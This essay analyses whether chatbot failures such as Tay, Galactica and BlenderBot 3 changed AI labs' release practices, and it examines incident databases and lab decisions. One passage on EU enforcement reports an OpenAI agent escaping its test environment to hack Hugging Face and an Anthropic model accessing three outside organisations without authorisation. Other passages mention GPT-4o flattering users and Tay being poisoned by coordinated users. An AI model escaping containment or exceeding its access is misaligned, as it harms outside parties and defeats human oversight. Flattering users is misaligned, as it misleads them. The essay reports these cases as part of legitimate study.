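The two best-known decisions to hold back a model in 2026 concerned what the model could do to computer systems and whether it would obey and tell the truth. Neither company gave offensive output, the main complaint about Tay, Luda and BlenderBot 3, as a reason. Galactica's fault was stating falsehoods confidently, which is at most loosely related to deception, because Galactica wasn't misleading anyone about its own actions.

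Developers still check for offensive output. Google's 2025 report describes content red-teaming, filters, and rules on subjects such as child safety and self-harm. Offensive output seems to have become a routine quality problem, which developers measure and reduce but rarely treat as a reason to cancel a launch. Gennai's remark about fairness supports this, since a company that will launch at 80 or 85 percent has decided how much bias it will accept. The public failures may have helped make the tests routine, but they can't explain why labs now hold models back over abilities, such as hacking into a bank, that no chatbot had before 2023.

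### Why a before-and-after comparison fails

If somebody filled in the coding sheet for every large release since 2016, they could compare releases before and after a failure, and the difference would look like the failure's effect.

The effect of Galactica's failure on release practice can't be isolated, because Meta released the model on 15 November 2022 and ChatGPT followed 15 days later. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, Microsoft had launched Bing Chat and capped its conversations, someone had leaked Llama, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and Google had opened Bard. Any change in release practice in early 2023 could have come from one or several of these events. Fewer such events surrounded Tay's failure in 2016, but few companies were releasing large chatbots then, so there are few releases to compare. The Transparency Index doesn't help in either case, because its first edition came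 out after all four failures.

It is also hard to tell what caused the release decisions of 2026. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. Penalties for breaching those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, eight weeks before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI didn't give the law as its reason, but a study of dates alone couldn't rule it out.

Economists deal with this by comparing two groups over the same period, one of which was more exposed to the event:

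estimated effect = change in the more exposed group − change in the less exposed group

In an invented example, labs close to a failure reported red-teaming for 20 percent of their releases before it and 70 percent afterwards, while other labs went from 30 to 65 percent. Comparing only the first group before and after would give an estimated effect of 50 percentage points. But the other labs rose by 35 points, presumably because of research, competition or law, and subtracting that rise reduces the estimate to 15 points.

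The method depends on comparison with a less exposed group, and for Tay or Galactica there was almost no such group because everyone in the field read about them on the same day. If the distant labs also learned from the failure, it caused part of their 35-point change, and the estimated effect of 15 points is too low.

There are also too few labs to tell an effect from chance. Suppose one lab out of six had a failure and afterwards tightened its practice more than the other five. Even if the failure had no effect, there is a one-in-six chance that this lab would tighten the most. If two of the six had failures and both tightened more than the rest, the chance is one in 15. If only one lab had a failure, it would take 20 labs to bring the chance down to one in 20, the usual threshold in social science, and the 2025 index covered only 13 companies.

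A useful comparison of more and less exposed labs would need a measure of exposure that researchers choose before looking at the results, such as whether a lab sold chatbots to the public or how much the press in its country covered the failure. Researchers would also need several years of coded releases from before the failure, to check that the two groups had been changing at the same pace, and would have to include models that labs held back. The comparison would also require that no other event affected only one of the groups at the same time.

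The Lee Luda scandal may come closest to a natural experiment. Developers in South Korea must have heard far more about it than developers elsewhere, and it happened almost two years before ChatGPT's release. But the South Korean regulator fined Lee Luda's developer, ScatterLab, within months, which also warned mainly South Korean companies. A comparison with Japanese or American chatbot makers would therefore measure the combined effect of the scandal and the fine.

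## What incident databases can and cannot show

One could count failures after release instead of comparing how labs release models. If labs had learned from Tay or Galactica, similar failures should have become rarer. The totals in the public databases of AI failures keep rising, but that alone does not show that labs learned nothing.

### How an event gets into a database

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. Editors then decide whether an AI system played a large enough part in a harm or near miss for the event to count. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, this process produces good records but is slow and favours English-language media and prominent cases.

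The AIAAIC Repository also takes submissions from the public. Its scope is wider, covering controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI. Only premium members get free access to its data on the impact of each case.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes its largely automatic monitor in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One of OpenAI's language models discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. Another model then compares each new event with the ten most similar ones in the monitor and merges any that match. The OECD adds articles to an event for only four days, and expects later ones to appear as separate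 events.

Tay's record shows how much an incident count depends on the counting rules. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* contains 28 reports and dates the episode to 24 March 2016, though one classification on the same page gives 23 March. The database's *Taybot* page lists no other incident, so Tay counts as one incident despite the 28 reports.

Most of the 28 reports cover the same first two days, one covers Tay's accidental return a week later, and two are mainly about Zo, Microsoft's next chatbot. The editors' rule is to merge events that share causes, harms and an AI system. Zo was a different system, but its reports are in the same incident as Tay's, so anyone who searched only incident titles could easily miss what it did. Under the OECD's four-day limit, Tay's return might have become a second incident and the coverage of Zo a third, unless the similarity check had merged them.

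Classifications can mislead too. An automatic classification on Tay's page lists AI as the main cause and the harm as unintentional, but Peter Lee blamed a coordinated attack, and MITRE files it under data poisoning. A researcher looking for deliberate attacks could therefore miss Tay in this database, though they would find it in MITRE's catalogue.

### What the totals contain

According to Stanford HAI, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024. The annual number had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reached a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. Its total, including hazards, rose from about 18,912 on 9 November 2026 to about 19,660 on 5 December, or roughly 29 entries a day.

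Some of this growth reflects how hard people search for incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 109 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026, which brought its numbering to 1470. Many were older events that Atherton found by searching news from the Balkans and southeastern Europe, including a fake video of the footballer Luka Modrić from 2023. Such searches raise the totals for past years, so the 55 percent increase may change.

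Few of the 109 incidents resembled Tay, so fixing everything that went wrong with Tay would hardly have changed the total. The largest group was 22 cases of scams and consumer fraud using fake or manipulated media, and another 16 incidents involved political misinformation. Only nine concerned chatbots and AI companions, and most of those involved self-harm, delusions, emotional dependence or dangerous advice.

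The OECD's total includes events in which AI harmed nobody. In early December 2026, the monitor listed warnings about AI from Bill Gates and the head of MI6 as hazards. It also had two entries for a single fall in Bitcoin's price, which investors' fears about AI and encryption had helped cause.

### Why a rising count can hide a falling rate

Suppose journalists report 5 chatbot failures in a year when people hold 1 million conversations with chatbots, and 20 failures some years later, when people hold 100 million.

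change in rate = change in failures ÷ change in conversations = 4 ÷ 100 = 1/25

The count of failures has quadrupled from 5 to 20, although the rate has fallen from 5 per million conversations to 0.2. The count still matters because 20 failures can hurt more people than 5, but it can't show whether a typical conversation has become safer.

Also, only a fraction of failures are reported, and that fraction can change. The table uses the same invented figures for reports and conversations but varies how journalists and editors count failures.

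| What else changed | Failures in the first year | Failures in the later year | Rate per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 20 | Falls from 5 to 0.2 |
| Half the later cases count only under a broader definition | 5 | 10 | Falls from 5 to 0.1 |
| Journalists found 1 failure in 10, and now find 1 in 5 | 50 | 100 | Falls from 50 to 1 |
| Journalists found 1 in 10, and now find 1 in 100 | 50 | 2,000 | Falls from 50 to 20 |
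| Journalists found 1 in 10, and now find 1 in 500 | 50 | 10,000 | Rises from 50 to 100 |

The same 20 reports could therefore reflect a large improvement or chatbots that fail twice as often. The last row is plausible because a rude chatbot was a novelty in 2016 and most journalists would ignore one now. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted coverage into 14 themes and found that the share of attention was rising for some, falling for others, and intermittent for the rest.

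Definitions and methods also change. The OECD published its current definitions in May 2024 and replaced its older machine-learning methods with language models that November. It has been relabelling earlier entries to match, but until it finishes, a jump in the counts around November 2024 could come partly from the change in method.

Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders on whether their organisations had experienced AI incidents, which gives a rate rather than just a count. The share who said yes was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025, while the AI Incident Database's annual count rose by more than half. But among the organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30 to 50 percent. The survey also covers companies that use AI in general, so it provides little evidence about chatbot launches.

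The OECD reports that incidents have declined as a share of all AI news. But that share would also fall if news outlets published more articles about AI companies' stock prices, even if chatbots were no safer.

Even if we knew the rate of failures per conversation, we couldn't tell from the rate alone why it had fallen. If most new users ask for recipes and help with emails, the rate of offensive replies will fall even at a lab that doesn't test its models.

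### BlenderBot 3's denominator

Meta published the rate at which users flagged BlenderBot 3's messages as inappropriate. Pineau reported 0.11 percent, which would be 1.1 million flagged messages in a billion. The original launch post by Shuster and colleagues had put the rate at 0.16 percent, or 1.6 million in a billion.

Those figures depend on which users chose to give feedback. A year later, in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed about 228,000 conversations from the demo's first 15 weeks, with 2.8 million bot messages. By then 31 percent of users had given feedback, but they had reacted to fewer than one message in twenty. Most unflagged messages were therefore unrated rather than approved.

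The team also paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the messages from both ordinary and hostile conversations, with three people rating each message. They counted a conversation as hostile if a safety classifier flagged more than 5 percent of its messages.

| Share of bot messages | All conversations | Ordinary | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users flagged as inappropriate | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
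| Paid raters judged inappropriate | 1.1% | 0.59% | 2.4% |

The raters found about eleven times as many inappropriate messages as the users had flagged. In a billion messages, that would be 11 million rather than 1 million. About 30 percent of participants held hostile conversations or sent toxic messages, despite Meta's rule against provoking the bot. The bot was four times as likely to say something inappropriate in a hostile conversation, but users in those conversations flagged no more messages than other users did, so people who provoke a bot evidently don't often report its insults.

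Users' flags also included false alarms, as the raters thought 45.8 percent of the messages flagged as inappropriate were good. A company that relied on flags alone would miss most of the bad replies and spend almost half its time on ones the raters thought were fine.

The full dataset that Meta released in 2023 has more than 353,000 conversations, 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback. Xu and colleagues explained that it covers only American adults who chose to share their conversations. People who had deliberately gotten the bot to produce slurs may have been less willing to share.

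Despite these gaps, Meta was able to measure an improvement after training a new version, BlenderBot 3x, on the conversations and feedback. Raters judged 94.4 percent of its replies good, compared with 85.3 percent for the original. This supports Pineau's argument that public demos help developers build better chatbots. An incident database would not show this improvement, because news outlets don't report bad replies that a chatbot has stopped giving.

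### Did Tay's failure happen again?

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. This looked like a repeat of what happened with Tay nine years earlier on the same site, then called Twitter.

According to Stanford HAI, the posts appeared shortly after an update that had relaxed Grok's safety filters. xAI removed them and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies. In its apology on 12 July, xAI blamed code that had been active for 16 hours and was separate from the underlying language model. The code instructed Grok not to worry about offending people who were politically correct and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so Grok also produced hate speech when it replied in threads full of it.

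Exactly how Tay worked is less certain. An article in the AI Incident Database reports that Dennis Mortensen, an entrepreneur, thought Tay fed users' "exact conversations" back into its data. If so, one person's abuse could affect what Tay told somebody else.

| | Tay, 2016 | Grok, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What started it | A coordinated attack by users | A change that xAI made to the bot's instructions |
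| How hateful text got in | Users' messages, which Tay repeated and probably reused | Posts in the thread that Grok was answering |
| When it happened | On the bot's first day | After an update to a bot that had been public for well over a year |
| Would a ban on learning from users have prevented it? | Probably, unless Tay was only repeating messages on command | No |
| Would red-teaming the new version have caught it? | Possibly | Probably |

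An important similarity between the failures is that both bots answered hostile strangers in public. If Grok had been restricted to private messages, as Zo was, its posts would not have spread so easily, but the restriction would also have removed much of the reason for putting Grok on X.

Grok's failure counts against the claim that the whole industry learned from Tay, but it does not show whether Microsoft did, because a different company, xAI, made Grok. Tay was famous, and critics of xAI argued that weakening the safeguards had made the harm predictable. If they were right, xAI may have known the risk and accepted it to get a less inhibited bot.

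Less than three months before Grok's failure, an OpenAI update caused GPT-4o to flatter users. That case is closer to Grok's in mechanism than Tay is, because both companies introduced the fault by changing a chatbot that many people were already using. Staged release and red-teaming at launch don't prevent such faults if later updates skip them.

Galactica's fault, inventing references, has more clearly returned. Ten of the incidents Atherton listed concern unreliable court papers, journalism and official documents. In one, an American appeals court sanctioned lawyers over allegedly fake citations. In another, a draft of South Africa's national AI policy reportedly referred to works that don't exist. Far more people write with AI now than in 2022, so invented references may have become rarer per document. But labs haven't eliminated them, and they now keep products with this fault online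 with warnings, whereas Meta withdrew its demo.

### Whether developers use the databases

A database entry could change how a company releases models only if people at the company read it. Tay's entry can't have influenced Zo or the 2018 bot guidelines, because the AI Incident Database didn't exist yet. The entry is labeled "Responded", but the response is Lee's 2016 post, which was about the failure, not the entry. Richards and colleagues' reading of such statements also gives little reason to think entries prompt specific changes.

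Many of the people who build these tools want to help governments in particular. The OECD wants to inform policy, and Time reports that researchers who use AI to sort incidents by type and severity hope to help policymakers spot trends. One of them, Mylius, is working with the AI Incident Database on methods borrowed from disease surveillance. Health officials have a similar problem when reported cases rise, because they have to work out whether an illness is spreading or doctors are testing more people.

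A launch rule or system card that cites an incident database entry as the reason for a new test would be better evidence of influence on labs. An outsider could then check whether the test would have caught the original failure, and whether the lab ran it on its next model.

### What compulsory reports would add

Some recent laws require companies to report incidents themselves. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to tell the European Commission's AI Office about serious incidents and how they responded. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state agency.

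The European rules faced their first enforcement test in 2026, over two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office asked for more information about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitored the use of their models, the kind of detail news reports usually lack.

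Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. OpenAI filed a serious incident report that the Act may not have required, according to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. In early December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

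Compulsory reports could reveal failures that journalists never heard about and explain what caused them. They could also give regulators a dated list of promised fixes to check later. Researchers would benefit only if regulators published enough of this information, and would have to allow for a jump in the number of reported failures when reporting became compulsory.

These laws would still miss most failures like the four from 2016 to 2022. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. ScatterLab's use of private messages might qualify as such a breach, but Tay's tweets, BlenderBot 3's stereotype and Galactica's fake references probably wouldn't count as serious incidents. Nobody could calculate an incident rate from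 the reports unless companies also had to disclose how many conversations their chatbots held.

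## Would labs have released differently without the failures?

Nobody can observe what Google or Meta would have done if Microsoft had never put Tay on Twitter. But people in the industry have made claims about it, and most of those claims have implications for 2016 to 2022 that an outsider can check. For instance, if Tay scared companies away from public chatbots, we would expect few companies to have launched one in those years, and those that had a good one to have kept it private for fear of a similar scandal.

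### The "chatbot winter"

When Meta launched BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, Mary Williamson, a research manager there, told The Verge that Tay had caused a "chatbot winter" in which institutions were afraid of public demos. The claim suited Meta, which could present its own demo as the end of that period. But a press report published after ChatGPT's launch, and reposted by Kowatek, similarly described the big technology companies as "skittish" since Tay, while labs such as OpenAI released new versions quickly.

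About two years after Tay, Microsoft's researchers had a new conversational system trained on discussions from Twitter and Reddit. They wanted to improve it by letting large numbers of people talk to it, but Microsoft was wary because the system's mistakes could bring complaints and bad press. Bill Dolan, one of the researchers, said it was a problem if they couldn't put it in front of real users. He said this more than four years before ChatGPT, so he wasn't making excuses for having fallen behind.

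Even so, the public had plenty of chatbots to talk to.

| Chatbot | Who offered it | When | Where its replies came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoIce | Microsoft, in China | Before Tay, and still in 2020 | A mixture of components, many designed by hand |
| Cleverbot | Rollo Carpenter | Before Tay, and still in 2020 | A mixture of components |
| Mitsuku, later Kuki | Pandorabots | Free on the web by 2020 | Mostly hand-written rules |
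| Zo | Microsoft | From December 2016 | Technology from XiaoIce |
| DialoGPT | Microsoft | By early 2020, as a download | A language model |
| BlenderBot and BlenderBot 2 | Meta | 2020 and 2021 | A language model |
| Lee Luda | ScatterLab | December 2020, and again in 2022 | A database of messages at first |
| Character | Character Technologies | 2022 | A language model |

The dates for BlenderBot come from SiliconANGLE's *Meta AI unveils BlenderBot 3, an advanced chatbot that learns from interactions* (2022).

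Williamson was wrong if she meant that companies stopped offering chatbots. Microsoft, which had the most reason to be afraid, launched Zo within nine months. She was closer to the truth about chatbots that compose their own replies. Until 2022, most bots that ordinary people used relied heavily on rules, stored messages or other hand-built parts. DialoGPT did compose its replies, but Microsoft released it without the code that turned its predictions into a conversation, so users had to supply that themselves.

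Fear of another Tay would explain this pattern, since a model that writes its own sentences is harder to control than a list of approved ones. But those models were also bad at conversation. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Google's chatbot Meena and compared it with several others. People chatted with each bot about anything they liked, and judges decided whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The score was the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. Humans scored 86, Meena 79, Mitsuku and Cleverbot 56, DialoGPT 48 and XiaoIce 31.

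The team also built a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". On a fixed set of prompts, judges thought 70 percent of its replies made sense, compared with 62 percent of DialoGPT's. A company with a chatbot like DialoGPT had little to gain from showing it to the public, even if Tay had not failed.

These scores are not entirely fair to the other bots. Google invented the measure and used it to grade its own product, and XiaoIce was designed to keep people coming back rather than to give specific answers. Most of the volunteers who tested XiaoIce also shared one account, which confused its record of whom it was talking to. Still, Meena led its nearest rival by 23 points, and XiaoIce's testing problems can't explain the other bots' low scores.

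Demand was weak too. Fast Company's *Are we being led into yet another AI chatbot bubble?* reports that Tay, Zo and Facebook's Messenger bots, all part of a wave of chatbots around 2016, didn't catch on. Zo and the Messenger bots were open to the public, so fear of releasing them can't explain why they didn't catch on. Companies would probably have lost interest in chatbots for a few years even if Tay had never been offensive.

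Fortune (2023) suggested the opposite effect, that Tay's failure may have helped Microsoft get ahead of Google. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft learned how to prepare for hostile users while other companies learned only to be afraid. But Dolan's complaint shows that Microsoft was afraid too, at least in 2018. Because Tay can be used to explain both why one company was fast and why another was slow, it doesn't explain much without evidence of how it affected a particular decision.

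### Google keeps Meena and LaMDA to itself

Google is the best place to look for such a decision, because it had a fairly good chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT and didn't let the public use it. Weak technology is a less convincing explanation for Google than for DialoGPT.

Google announced Meena on 28 January 2020. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that Google was not releasing a demo yet because of safety and bias challenges, but might release the model to researchers in the coming months. They described the danger of a bot saying something offensive, which Tay had made famous, but didn't mention Tay.

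Meena's size was also a practical obstacle. A chatbot developer who worked at the software company Rasa said in VentureBeat that the model would probably take more than five seconds to reply on ordinary hardware. The developer also expected that few people would be comfortable giving Meena to their own users while Google was being so careful. If so, some of the caution of those years came from following Google's example rather than from the memory of Microsoft's failure.

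A 2023 *Wall Street Journal* article, republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, gives the fullest account of what happened inside Google. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer there, started Meena as a side project around 2018. Some employees worried about the risks of chatbots after what happened to Tay. The team still wanted to release Meena, even if only in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. According to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, Google's leaders refused because it didn't meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness.

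Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the type of model behind most modern chatbots, then joined the project. The team renamed the chatbot LaMDA and gave it more data and computing power. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai presented it at Google's annual conference, but only through two prerecorded conversations, in which it played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper airplane. The developers of Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, also experimented with LaMDA, but executives again did not release a public demo. De Freitas and Shazeer left late that year, although Pichai had asked them to stay, and founded the company that made Character.

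In January 2022, Thoppilan and colleagues called their method of measuring LaMDA's safety "very early work". That August, Google let some people try LaMDA in AI Test Kitchen, an invitation-only app. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reports that users got structured scenarios instead of an open conversation. This format would have hampered the people who attacked Tay, because they had been free to choose the subject. It would also have suited any company that knew its safety tests were unfinished.

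Apart from Tay, the *Journal* article names four possible reasons for Google's caution. Their dates show which decisions each could have influenced.

| Possible reason | Date | Meena, January 2020 | LaMDA, 2021 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay | 2016 | Possible | Possible |
| Protests over Project Maven, followed by the AI principles | 2018 | Possible | Possible |
| Timnit Gebru's departure | Late 2020 | Too late | Possible |
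| Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient | 2022 | Too late | Possible only in 2022 |
| Risk to search advertising | Throughout | Possible | Possible |

Project Maven was Google's contract with the US Department of Defense to use AI to identify possible drone targets. After employees protested, Google dropped the project and promised not to use its AI in weapons. Pichai also announced seven principles, including that AI should be "built and tested for safety". If Nemade is right, Google's leaders rejected Meena by applying these principles. The best-documented series of events leading to that decision therefore began with the Maven protest rather than with Tay, though Tay may have influenced how strictly the leaders applied the principles to a chatbot.

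Gebru's departure can't explain the decision on Meena, but it could have affected what Google did with LaMDA. She said Google fired her after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA. Google denied firing her and said her research wasn't rigorous enough. This public fight about the dangers of language models would have made it awkward for Google to release one.

Lemoine, an engineer who tested LaMDA, said that Google considered releasing a version of it in May 2022 but decided not to when his conclusions began to cause controversy inside the company. Google later fired him. One reason to doubt his account is that it gives him an important role. If it is true, Google was close to a release six months before ChatGPT and held back because of a claim about consciousness rather than fear of offensive tweets.

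The risk to search advertising is the only one of the five that can explain why Google behaved differently from other companies. OpenAI's staff also knew about Tay, but they released ChatGPT. OpenAI had no search engine to protect, while search advertising brought in most of Google's parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. Company size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Meta is also very large and put both BlenderBot 3 and Galactica online. A chatbot that makes things up does more damage to Google's main business than to Meta's, because people go to Google for answers and visit Meta's social networks to see what their friends are doing.

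Google's executives gave this reason at a staff meeting in December 2022. According to Gizmodo, Jeff Dean and Pichai argued that a chatbot's mistakes could damage users' trust in Google's other products. Dean mentioned bias, toxicity and safety, and complained that some competing models "make stuff up" when they are unsure. Slashdot's summary also links the "reputational risk" to wrong information. Techyes (2022) reports that the two men also said Google's language models were as capable as OpenAI's.

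Gizmodo's report on the meeting mentions Tay, but as the reporter's own example of a company releasing AI too early. It doesn't quote anyone at Google naming Tay. A reader who skims the article could easily think that Google's executives had given Tay as their reason.

The former employees' accounts vary in quality. Nemade spoke under his own name, and Adiwardana and Luong thanked him in their 2020 post, which confirms that he was involved. The reason he gave matches Google's public explanation at the time. But he left the project in 2020 and can't vouch for later decisions about LaMDA. De Freitas and Shazeer declined to be interviewed, so the account of their frustration comes from unnamed people. It also flattered their new company, because it implied that Google had held back something brilliant. Google confirmed that it had repeatedly barred the chatbot from wider release, for "various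 reasons", and said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people could safely use every day.

It is therefore well established that the refusals happened and that safety was the reason given in 2020. The evidence that Tay contributed to them is one sentence about unnamed employees, and the article doesn't say that those employees made the decision.

In December 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told an audience at Stanford that the company had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" (Brin (2025), in *Google Origins and AI Futures*). He also said that Google had underinvested in the technology and not taken it seriously enough. The fear he described is consistent with Google having learned from Tay, but he didn't mention Tay there, and anyone could have developed the same fear by talking to Google's own chatbot.

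Pichai had been less self-critical two months earlier. According to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, he said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later, and that in 2022 the product still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google. Outside testers had noticed some of those problems. Fortune (2023) reported that a Google writing tool produced boring, clichéd sentences with some gender bias, though one tester, Sloan, accepted that the company was being "thoughtful and cautious".

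Pichai's account makes Google look prudent, and nobody can check when Google would have launched if ChatGPT had not existed. Brin's account deserves somewhat more trust because he was admitting a mistake. But both men describe a company worried about its own chatbot's faults and its reputation. Google would probably have withheld Meena even if Tay had never existed, because it already had a valuable reputation, a set of principles and a chatbot that could say offensive things. Without Tay, though, the team might have found it easier to argue for a small demo.

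### Anthropic's 2022 chatbot

Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot suggests that labs can be cautious for reasons unrelated to public failures. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), Anthropic explained that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and tried to be careful about demonstrating its most advanced models. By then it had begun releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

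Anthropic published this explanation three years before Dario Amodei's 2026 remarks, so he did not invent the reason long afterward. But it was published after ChatGPT's release, when Anthropic was starting to sell Claude and had to explain why its earlier caution no longer applied.

Amodei later described the danger as a race between companies. In an interview for Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, he compared the decision to withhold Claude to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He thought careful companies lost customers to those that took risks. He suspected that withholding Claude had been right but said it was "not totally clear-cut". In 2026, according to NDTV, he called the decision a "one-time overhang". NDTV explains that Anthropic had a temporary edge over its competitors.

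If Anthropic had feared a scandal like Tay's, it should have released Claude once its tests showed that the chatbot could withstand hostile users, whatever its competitors were doing. If it feared starting a race, it should have waited until someone else had started one. Anthropic began deploying Claude after ChatGPT came out, and gave its competitors' progress as the reason.

Commercial pressure would also explain the timing, since a company that sees a competitor's chatbot succeed will want its own. Anthropic also had only about 50 employees in the summer of 2022, and running a public chatbot takes a lot of work. The timing is therefore stronger evidence against fear of a scandal than for Amodei's explanation. The cost of Anthropic's decision supports his explanation better. Perrigo estimates that it was probably billions of dollars, although nobody could have known in 2022 how popular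 ChatGPT would be.

Anthropic's critics doubt that its caution achieved much. Some say building such advanced models adds to competitive pressure, even if the company releases them late. The race that Amodei wanted to avoid began about three months later anyway.

Anthropic is also unusual. Amodei had worried at OpenAI that market incentives could undermine safety, and he left with several colleagues to found a lab whose stated purpose was safety research. People with those concerns would have been careful with or without Tay, so we can't infer from Anthropic's decision whether Microsoft or Meta, whose managers had other priorities, would have become careful without a public embarrassment.

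### Galactica and ChatGPT

Joelle Pineau said in 2023 that Galactica failed because Meta had misjudged people's expectations. If she was right, the same model might have survived with a quieter launch. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT 15 days after Galactica was close to a test of this. ChatGPT also wrote plausible nonsense, but it became one of the most successful software products ever.

| | Galactica | ChatGPT |
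|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help scientists find, combine and write up knowledge | Answer questions and converse about almost anything |
| The developer's claims | Could organise science better than search engines | A research preview, with a list of its faults |
| Further training | None in the demo, by Taylor's account | Example conversations and rankings from human trainers |
| Refusals | Blank results for some search terms | Declined some requests, plus a filter for unsafe content |
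| Maker | Meta | OpenAI |
| After the criticism | Demo withdrawn on the third day | Stayed online |

The purpose mattered because it determined what counted as a mistake. Gizmodo mentions that ChatGPT's first users asked it for poetry and parody Bible verses, and a parody verse can't be false. Galactica was meant for writing scientific papers and literature reviews, where a single invented reference is a serious fault. Its audience was also unusually good at finding such faults, because scientists asking about their own field will notice at once if the chatbot credits a colleague with a nonexistent paper.

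Meta and OpenAI both warned users, so the existence of warnings can't explain the difference. Meta's disclaimers appeared next to much bolder promises, including Yann LeCun's tweet that Galactica would produce a paper from a prompt. OpenAI made few promises that a wrong answer could contradict. *Ask Me Anything* (2026) looks for the causes of the excitement about chatbots in companies' website presentations and prominent technology figures' posts on X. That supports Pineau's view that presentation matters, but the success of one chatbot can't show that a different presentation would have saved another.

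ChatGPT's extra training also made it a better chatbot. A user who asked both models for an article on the benefits of eating glass would probably have had more trouble getting one from ChatGPT. Because the models differed in purpose, promises, training and maker, the comparison can't show which difference was decisive.

Other pairs of releases let us hold one of these things constant. Meta made both BlenderBot 3 and Galactica but withdrew only Galactica's demo. Meta had presented BlenderBot 3 as an experiment, and Fortune (2022) reported that since Tay, people had come to regard offensive replies as a necessary part of training a chatbot. This pair suggests that presentation made a difference, though the two systems also had different faults.

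How much a chatbot's errors hurt a company depends partly on which company made it. One wrong answer from Google's Bard helped push down its parent company's shares, while ChatGPT's many wrong answers did OpenAI no comparable harm. Investors may have been reacting to Google's whole position in AI rather than to the error. But the episode fits what Dean had told Google's staff two months earlier, that the company had more to lose than a startup.

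Galactica counts as a failure largely because Meta withdrew the demo. If Meta had left it online with a stronger warning, as it did with BlenderBot 3, people might remember Galactica as a clumsy forerunner of ChatGPT. Rivals could therefore have concluded either that they should test models more carefully or only that they should promise less.

### Would red-teaming and staged release have come anyway?

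The best argument that labs would have adopted these practices without the failures is that nearly all of them have documented origins elsewhere. Staged release came from OpenAI's fear of propaganda, model cards from research on biased image software, and red-teaming from the army and computer security. Researchers had also studied hostile users long before Tay.

Labs have also adopted release rules since then without a chatbot scandal to prompt them. Perrigo reports that by 2024 Anthropic had promised not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies. These policies deal with what future models might be able to do. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, warned that such promises "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive", but even a policy that is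 later abandoned is evidence of why the company adopted it.

On the other hand, Zo's restrictions are hard to explain without Tay's failure. Computer security had also used red teams for decades before anybody tried them on chatbots, so knowing about the method wasn't enough. Someone still had to persuade managers to pay for it, and a famous failure makes that easier.

Some of the apparently independent origins also depend on work that Tay influenced. Google's LaMDA team, for example, borrowed the idea of a separate safety filter from Facebook's researchers. If Tay had never happened and Facebook had put less effort into this problem, other labs would have had less to borrow.

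People who say that a practice would have come "anyway" seldom say when. For each practice, we can look for the first time a lab adopted it, or something close to it, for reasons mostly unrelated to a chatbot failure. That date puts a rough upper limit on how much the failures could have sped up its adoption.

| Practice | First clear case | First case with a largely separate reason | Most the failures could have brought it forward |
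|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a chatbot in private messages and away from sensitive subjects | Zo, 2016 | None documented | Unknown, perhaps years |
| Releasing a language model in stages | GPT-2, 2019 | The same case | Little or nothing |
| Opening a language model only to approved users | GPT-3, 2020 | The same case | Little or nothing |
| Paying people to attack a chatbot over a whole conversation | Facebook, 2020 | OpenAI's expert testing of DALL-E 2, 2022 | About two years |
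| Publishing model cards | Proposed in 2018 | The same case | Little or nothing |

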